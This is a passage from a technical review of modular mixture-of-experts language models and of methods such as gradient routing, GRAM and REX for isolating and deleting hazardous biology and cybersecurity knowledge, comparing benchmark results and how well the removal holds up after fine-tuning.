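Across the benchmarks, EMO loses about 1 point with a quarter of its experts (32) and about 3 with an eighth (16), while the standard model loses about 10 and 15. The gap is larger relative to guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU. EMO keeps 92% of its advantage over guessing with 32 experts and 84% with 16. If the standard model starts from roughly the same score, it loses more than half of its advantage with 32 experts and most of it with 16.

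These are weak models, though. An accuracy of 42.8% on MMLU is far below the 59.8% that Qwen1.5-MoE scored in the SEUF experiments. GSM8K accuracy is mostly flat from 16 experts upward, which is a good result for EMO but would be easier to achieve with a model that solves only 12% of the problems. The rise after fine-tuning occurs in both the full model and the subsets.

In one GSM8K problem, the models had to work out how much longer one boy slept than another. With eight experts, the standard model wrote a name and then the number 2005 over and over. With 32, it wrote fluent English but got the answer wrong. EMO solved the problem with eight. This is one of a few chosen examples, but it suggests that the standard model's eight-expert subset had lost the ability to write sentences, whether or not it could still do arithmetic.

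EMO performed similarly well whether Wang and colleagues chose experts by the router's ranking or with Easy-EP, an existing method that prunes experts using a few worked examples. For the standard model, Easy-EP beat the router's ranking when they kept many experts, but accuracy still fell steeply as the subsets shrank. Random subsets of EMO's experts quickly fell to chance, so the experts are not interchangeable. One validation question was enough to choose a good subset of EMO, although the router also processed several solved examples that came with the question. Without the examples, accuracy fell a little when there were few questions to select on.

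A user who needs only a small model could also train one from scratch. In shorter runs of 130 billion tokens, EMO's subsets of 32 experts matched or beat a standard model trained with 32 experts, and its subsets of eight matched or beat a dense model of the same size. The comparison favours EMO in one respect, because its subset changes with each category while the same small model is used for all of them.

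The exception was the "other" category, where EMO's small subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it isn't a specific task. It has about 8% of the test questions in MMLU. They see the failure as evidence that abilities in EMO are localized, which is plausible, since questions on many subjects need experts from many groups. Because the category is left out, the headline figures hold for users who know in advance which subject they need.

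### Topics instead of word classes

To see how the experts had specialized, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 training documents and grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, an AI system, then wrote a short description of each cluster. The standard model's clusters were word classes, such as prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be", much like the experts Zoph and colleagues found in ST-MoE. EMO's clusters were topics, such as health and wellness, news reporting, American politics, and film and music. In EMO, nearly all the tokens of a health article fell into the health cluster. In the standard model, the article's largest cluster was possessives and definite articles, which appear in text on any topic.

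Part of this follows from the training rule, which makes tokens in one document use similar experts. But the rule does not require two health articles to share a pool, and EMO could have divided documents by length, style or source. In a second analysis, Wang and colleagues took 20 million documents already labeled with one of 24 topics and averaged the routing probabilities for each topic, which didn't depend on an AI system's descriptions. In the standard model, most pairs of topics had a cosine similarity above 0.6. In EMO, similarities were mostly below 0.4, and topics that people would consider related were closer together. The separation was clearest in the later layers, and neither model's early layers distinguished topics much.

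This is stronger evidence of routing by subject than any of the earlier analyses gave for standard models, but it is evidence only about routing. The first token of every document went to a cluster of its own, and from the second token onward the model usually settled into a routing pattern that often stayed the same to the end. This is hard to reconcile with a router that recognizes subjects, because one word rarely reveals the subject of a text. It may reveal the format, such as code or a forum post, and the routing might partly follow that.

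### Converting a finished model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a standard model could become modular after pretraining. They took one already trained on 1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with the pool rule. EMO trained on the same final 50 billion tokens but followed the rule from the beginning. The figures are for MMLU without fine-tuning.

| Experts kept | EMO | Converted model |
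|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| All 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |

The converted model lost 3.5 points with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16. Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining from scratch is important, and describe the converted model as showing signs of modularity. That understates the result, because 5% more training cut the standard model's drops of roughly 10 and 15 points by more than half. Fairly short training under the new rule reorganized much of the model's division of labour, although Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that routing in OLMoE settles very early might suggest that this division is fixed once a model is finished. The experiment doesn't show whether knowledge moved between experts or the subsets only learned to work without the missing ones, since either would raise the scores in the table.

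### Keeping experts is not removing knowledge

All these tests keep a subject's experts and discard the others. None deletes the health experts and checks whether the remaining 96 can still answer questions about health. EMO's training rule does nothing to stop the other experts from learning about health, because it assigns pools by document rather than by fact. A newspaper report on a measles outbreak probably uses the news pool, so the experts in that pool learn how measles spreads. A novel about an epidemic teaches some of the same facts to the fiction experts.

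Deleting the experts chosen for one subject would also affect others. If each of the 17 MMLU categories keeps 32 of a layer's 128 experts, the average expert is kept for about four categories. With 16 experts per category, the average is about two. The overlap could be spread over all the experts or concentrated in a few widely used ones, which a developer could avoid deleting.

Experts outside a subset still affect the answers when they are available. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts on its own, then put the changed experts back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the subset did on its own.

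The EMO paper suggests that a developer could switch off the clusters for gambling or adult content in an app for children, or allow only some users to reach biomedical knowledge. To do so safely, the developer would need to run the removal tests that Jin and colleagues run on models after deleting experts, and a relearning test if the weights are public. EMO's routing makes this experiment more promising than in a standard model.

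### Assigning experts by label

EMO replaced an older approach in which developers decided beforehand which text each expert would learn from. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gave every layer eight experts, one for each source of text in the training data, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit. During training, every token went to the expert for its document's source. The model needed no learned router, and because each expert received the same amount of text, it needed no balancing loss.

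The fixed labels helped some sources and hurt others. In the largest models, average perplexity was 13.8, the same as for a dense model that had the same training budget:

| Source | Dense model | One expert per source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| Product reviews | 14.0 | 12.6 |
| Web text | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| News | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Reddit | 28.4 | 30.6 |

Web text, news and Reddit are varied and overlap with other sources, so an expert trained on only one source misses useful text elsewhere. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that source labels are "too rigid". They improved the average to 13.4 by estimating how likely the text so far was to come from each source and mixing the experts in those proportions. The mixture was slightly better than the dense model on Reddit but still worse on web text and news, and it has to run several experts per token.

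Their removal test is better than the EMO experiments in one respect, because it includes a model that never saw the removed text. For each source, they disabled its expert and measured perplexity on that source, then retrained the model from scratch with the source replaced by old books. These models were small, with 125 million parameters per GPU.

| Source | All experts | Its expert disabled | Never trained on it |
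|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| News | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling an expert removed most of the benefit of training on its source, but less of it for medicine, where the model without its expert still predicted the papers clearly better than a model retrained without them. The difference may be in the attention layers and embeddings, which had trained on all eight sources. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the content. Perplexity also measures style and vocabulary, not only facts, so a model may predict court opinions badly because it has lost the format of legal citations.

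In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B, one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. Each copy got better at its own subject and worse at others. The code model's score on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 58.5 to 29.9. They then combined the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original model in one mixture-of-experts model, and averaged the attention weights.

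The merged model needed another 80 billion tokens of training on all the data together, with a balancing loss. During that training, the mathematics expert may have learned some code and the code expert some history, so the labels describe each expert's initial training. This mixing helps with Sukhbaatar and colleagues' goal of a model that is good at everything, but it makes clean removal less likely.

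In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) avoided joint training so that organizations could contribute experts without sharing their data. They trained a public 7-billion-parameter model on web text with news and creative writing removed. For each of seven closed collections, such as news, code or academic papers, they added a second expert and trained only that expert and its router row. They then combined all eight experts into one model, which runs four of them per token.

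A single-subject expert again performs poorly outside its subject. In the four-expert version, the code expert alone scored 30.0 on MMLU, against 57.0 for the public model. The merged model averaged 47.8 over a broad set of tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with the same data and twice the computation. Keeping the data separate therefore lowers the average by up to 3.7 points, although some of that gap comes from the extra computation. When Shi and colleagues imitated Branch-Train-MiX but allowed only public text in the joint training, the resulting model averaged 40.0.

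All of these methods need enough labelled text to train each expert. Each expert in FlexOlmo trained on 50 billion tokens, and the mathematics collection was so small that its expert trained on it three times. Virology would be harder still, because its label would have to cover passages scattered across textbooks, news reports and forum posts. EMO doesn't need labels, but its developers can't decide in advance that virology will have its own experts.

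FlexOlmo offers a guarantee that EMO and DEMix can't match. Only one expert and its router row learn from a closed collection, so deleting them removes the collection's influence from the model. An optional step, which tunes all the router rows together on public text that resembles the closed data, weakens this guarantee slightly. When Shi and colleagues tested the guarantee by removing the news expert, scores on generating news articles fell and scores on other tasks hardly changed. The drop could not have been large, since the public model, trained without the news collection, already scored 76.0 on that task and the complete model scored 80.7. The guarantee covers a collection of text but not the facts in it. A fact from the news collection may also appear on the public web pages used to train the frozen weights, and it would stay in those weights after the news expert was deleted.

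## REX: moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

DEMix and FlexOlmo tie knowledge to particular experts by deciding which expert runs on which text. *Gradient routing* instead uses labels to decide which weights each text can update during training. Text that the developer has marked mainly updates a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. The first versions required training a model from scratch. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory adapted gradient routing to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), adds new experts to a model, steers hazardous text towards them and deletes them before release.

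### Deciding which weights learn

In ordinary training, a text can change every weight that helped to process it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies these changes by a mask that depends on the text, so a developer can block some weights from learning from it. In one experiment, the researchers added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the data, mainly updated the added neurons, which the researchers then deleted. When they labelled every forest story, leaving those stories out of training gave the most durable removal. But when they labelled only some, deleting the neurons worked better than leaving out the labelled stories, though the model also became worse at other stories.

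They attribute the advantage to *absorption*. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled forest stories. The prediction error on these is then already low, so training does less to make the rest of the network learn the same thing. This would help with a subject as scattered as virology.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing the updates for 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to a small block of neurons. Deleting the block hurt performance on ordinary text about as much as on virology, so they repaired the model with 32 steps of general training and then retrained it briefly on two virology documents. Perplexity ended about 20% above its original value on virology and 3% above it on general text, a real but small difference.

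In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a much tougher relearning test. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Biology articles updated only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. They then deleted the reserved weights and fine-tuned the model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

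| Model | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Reserved weights deleted | 92 million |

The model with the deleted weights relearned biology as slowly as one that had never seen the articles. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

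*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes GRAM, which adds a small feed-forward module for each sensitive subject beside every ordinary feed-forward network. GRAM resembles a mixture-of-experts layer without a router, because the label on the text decides which module runs. In the main experiment, a batch of virology text always updated the virology module but updated the rest of the network only half the time. At deployment, a developer could switch the module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

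The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. This single run approximately matched five models trained separately on filtered data, on both retained and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. Another approach that needed little compute, training on general text alone and then adding a small adapter for each subject, worked about as well, although performance generally fell when several adapters ran together.

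GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. On the removed subjects, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85, where lower means better removal. The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The removal also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subject, though that is a small attack. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives instruction tuning, and they call the work preliminary. Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

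All three methods keep knowledge out of most of the network while the model first learns it, so a developer who has already pretrained a large model would have to pretrain it again to use them.

### Copying the experts that biology uses

REX starts with a pretrained mixture-of-experts model. Jin and colleagues tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Intern-S2, a model for scientific work. Each model routes a token to eight experts per layer, out of 256 in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and 128 in Gemma 4. The researchers used the biosecurity and cybersecurity collections that accompany WMDP, one at a time, as hazardous text, and educational web pages as general text.

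In every layer, they counted how often each expert ran on the two kinds of text and took the difference:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}}$$

They then copied the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router rows, and added the copies to the layer. In Qwen3.5, this added 320 experts to the original 10,240.

Subtracting the rate on general tokens addresses the weakness in SEUF's scoring. Suppose one expert runs on 60% of hazardous tokens and 58% of general ones, and another runs on 25% and 5%. A score based on hazardous text alone would choose the first, which is a general-purpose expert. The difference is 2 percentage points for the first and 20 for the second, so REX copies the second.

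Jin and colleagues keep the originals of the copied experts in the model but multiply them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for the same tokens, and setting the originals to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

### Separating the two kinds of text

The next stage, which Jin and colleagues call relocation, trains the routed experts and the routers and freezes everything else, including attention and the shared experts. Of the routed experts, hazardous text can update only the added ones, and general text can update only the original ones. During training, the router also cannot choose added experts for general text, so the original experts learn to handle it by themselves. Because nothing trains the original experts to keep their hazardous knowledge, Jin and colleagues expect it to fade.

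In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the paper lists a learning rate of zero for the added experts. They remained copies of ordinary experts, apart from a little random noise, so no further knowledge moved into them. Training changed only the originals and the routers. "Relocating" knowledge in these runs therefore meant duplicating experts already used for the subject, weakening the originals and training the router to prefer the duplicates.

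The router has to learn this preference because nobody labels the text when people use the model. Two extra losses train it. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of a token's routing weight that goes to added experts, over a batch and over all layers. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the *mass loss* is

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} 6\,\max(0,\; 0.75 - \bar z) & \text{on hazardous text} \\ \max(0,\; \bar z - 0.02) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

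If the added experts receive 40% of the weight on a batch of virology text, the loss is 6 × (0.75 − 0.40) = 2.1, and it falls to zero once they receive 75%.

A small share of the weight can still matter. An added expert could take eighth place on every general token with 1% of the weight, which is under the 2% ceiling, and the deletion would then change how the model processes every general token. The *rank loss* discourages this. Let $s$ be the eighth-highest score among the original experts for a general token and $h$ the highest score among the added ones:

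$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.1 - (s - h)\big)$$

With $s = 1.50$ and $h = 1.45$, the added expert is narrowly outside the top eight, so the loss is 0.05. It is zero when $h$ is 1.40 or lower. Jin and colleagues average this loss over general tokens and give it a weight of 30.

After training, the added experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on biosecurity text, compared with 17–27% just after copying. On cybersecurity text, for which the researchers had far less training material, the share rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. The separation on general text was imperfect. After biology training, Intern-S2's added experts still received 20% of the routing weight on general text, ten times the ceiling in the mass loss.

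### Excision and the unlearning step

Jin and colleagues then delete the added experts' weights and router rows. Much of the hazardous knowledge remains, so they finish with a light round of RMU, which scrambles the model's internal vectors on hazardous text. This step edits the remaining experts in three early layers. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
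|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Excision alone | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup alone, on the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Excision and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

Excision alone leaves Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 with about two thirds of their advantage over guessing, and Gemma 4 with 84%. On cybersecurity, the three models keep 56%, 59% and 90%, respectively. Unlearning accounts for most of the reduction, and relocation and excision lower the final biology score by a further 4 to 15 points.

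Some of the remaining knowledge may be in attention layers and shared experts, which relocation never trains. Some must also be in the thousands of routed experts that REX didn't copy. It copied only eight experts per layer, and a subject's facts may be spread over hundreds.

To check that any loss came from the chosen experts, Jin and colleagues took Intern-S2 after its biology relocation and removed eight random original experts per layer instead of the added ones. The WMDP score averaged 78.9% over five random draws, compared with 79.4% before removal, while removing the added experts cut it to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases. The 15-point drop is larger than the effect that disabling experts usually had on one subject in ordinary models, although REX deletes many more experts than those studies did.

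Random experts are a weak control because eight of them would carry about 3% of the routing weight on average, while the added experts carry more than 65% on hazardous text. A more informative control would delete the eight experts with the largest $\Delta_i$ from the original model, without any relocation training. If that also lowered the score by 15 points, the selection rule alone would account for the drop. The paper doesn't report this experiment.

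A second set of runs on Intern-S2 tested the parts of relocation separately:

| Relocation method | WMDP before excision | WMDP after excision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REX | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| Without blocking the added experts on general text | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| Without the routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Restricted updates only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

The full method has the lowest score after excision, and Jin and colleagues conclude that both additions help move knowledge out of the original experts. But excision lowers the score by roughly the same amount in every row. The additions mostly lower the score before excision, so they seem to make the whole model forget a little rather than concentrate more knowledge in the removable experts.

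### Putting the experts back

REX is meant to give the developer two models, a public one without the added experts and a full one for authorized users. The full version worked well in Qwen3.5, where the biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% when Jin and colleagues put the added experts back after the cleanup. They conclude that these experts store the target knowledge.

Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the reason. Before the cleanup, the added experts raised the score by 18.9 points, from 62.9% to 81.8%. After the cleanup, they raised it by 48.4 points. Their weights had not changed, so the extra 30 or so points can't come from new knowledge in them. More likely, the added experts let text bypass the damage. RMU makes the remaining experts in three layers produce disruptive outputs on hazardous text. When the added experts are present, the router sends most of that text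 to them, so later layers receive usable vectors and can draw on whatever knowledge they still have.

This works less well in Intern-S2, where the restored model reached only 61.9%. Restoring the added experts in just the three edited layers could test the explanation. If the score recovered almost fully, that would mean the knowledge was already elsewhere in the public model.

The distinction matters a great deal for weights that anyone can download, but little to a company that serves both versions from its own computers, because the company needs only a reliable switch.

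### The cost to harmless biology

The paper's abstract gives the cost to general ability on Qwen3.5 as less than 3 points of MMLU. That figure compares the public model with the full REX model, which had already lost some ability. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Most of the loss was in the ten MMLU subjects on biology and health:

| Model | Biology and health subjects: original → REX | All other subjects: original → REX |
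|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 |

A loss of 20 points is large for a public model that students and doctors might want to use. MMLU's virology section is presumably among the ten subjects, so part of the loss is intended. Removing cybersecurity knowledge had a similar side effect, lowering Qwen3.5's score on the four computer science subjects from 81.8% to 58.5%.

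Applying only the cleanup to Intern-S2 left its biology and health score at 85.8%. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU just suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while excision removes the knowledge itself along with related knowledge. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if REX were less selective. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. The overlap is probably large here, because the added experts are copies of those that run more often on biosecurity papers than on general web pages, and much of the difference between those two kinds of text is ordinary biology.

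### Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards

Jin and colleagues' strongest results come from fine-tuning the models to follow instructions. They fine-tuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. For REX, they put the added experts back, fine-tuned the full model, then removed the experts again. As a check, they also fine-tuned the model without putting the experts back.

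The comparison included nine unlearning methods, but Jin and colleagues set aside several that severely damaged the model. Each table cell gives the WMDP biology score before and after fine-tuning. The RMU baseline is a separately tuned version that edits all the weights in three layers, so its scores before fine-tuning differ from those of the cleanup step.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
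|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 → 82.2 | 66.9 → 83.0 | 28.6 → 77.4 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| REX, experts in place during fine-tuning | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| REX, fine-tuned after excision | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |

After RMU, Qwen3.5 regained almost all its biology knowledge when fine-tuned on text that was supposed to contain no biology. REX had the lowest WMDP score of any usable method after fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and subject. Its lead over the best baseline was 20 to 33 points on biology but smaller on cybersecurity, down to 1.5 points in Gemma 4 (34.0% against 35.5%). REX also reduced general ability more than RMU did. After biology removal and fine-tuning, its MMLU score was 2 to 3 points below RMU's on every model.

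The choice of competitors limits what we can conclude from REX's lead. Jin and colleagues did not test SEUF or any other unlearning method designed for mixture-of-experts models. They also left out methods built specifically to withstand later fine-tuning, although they discuss three of these.

Jin and colleagues argue that the added experts help because the router sends them tokens related to the hazardous subject, so whatever the model relearns from those tokens goes into weights that they later delete. This probably plays some part, but the fine-tuning text contained little biology to learn. It could matter as much that the added experts let tokens bypass the experts disrupted by the cleanup. Without the added experts, any token that resembles hazardous text reaches the disrupted experts, the prediction error rises, and fine-tuning repairs them. With the added experts present, such tokens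 mostly avoid the disrupted experts, so fine-tuning has less error to correct and repairs them less.

The last row of the table is more relevant for open weights, because people who download the public model don't have the added experts and can only fine-tune without them. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning after excision brought the scores to 63.0% and 64.6%, almost the same as after excision alone (62.9% and 64.3%), as if 250 million tokens of unrelated text had undone the whole cleanup and left only the effect of excision. Gemma 4 resisted fine-tuning better, ending 14 points below its score after excision alone. The cybersecurity scores ended at about 36% on all three models.

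Excision still helped after this training. In Qwen3.5, the same cleanup without excision ended at 78.8%, 16 points higher than with it. But the 63% reached with excision is still most of the way back to the original. A downloader would also start from the version that the developer had already fine-tuned, at 42.8%, and Jin and colleagues did not train that version any further.

### No test of deliberate relearning

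The REX experiments do not test how quickly hazardous knowledge returns when a finished model is fine-tuned on hazardous text. Researchers ran some version of this test on each of the three pretraining methods, using as little as two documents (Cloud and colleagues) and as much as 92 million biology tokens (Shilov and colleagues). The REX researchers deliberately kept life-science material out of the later training, so their results apply to developers or users who fine-tune for some other purpose, not to someone trying to recover the virology knowledge.

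Such a person would probably succeed. If text without biology can raise the excised Qwen3.5 from 32% to 63%, a few million tokens of virology papers should raise it at least as far, and probably faster. The token count that Shilov and colleagues used would measure how much faster. Nobody is likely to pretrain a second Qwen3.5 without biology as a baseline, but the same count for the RMU-only model would at least show whether excision delays relearning.

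All the evidence so far also comes from the method's developers, who used one random seed for every training run. Some of the differences they rely on are small enough for this to matter, such as the 1.5-point lead in Gemma 4 and the gaps of a few points between versions of relocation, but the 20-point differences on biology are too large.
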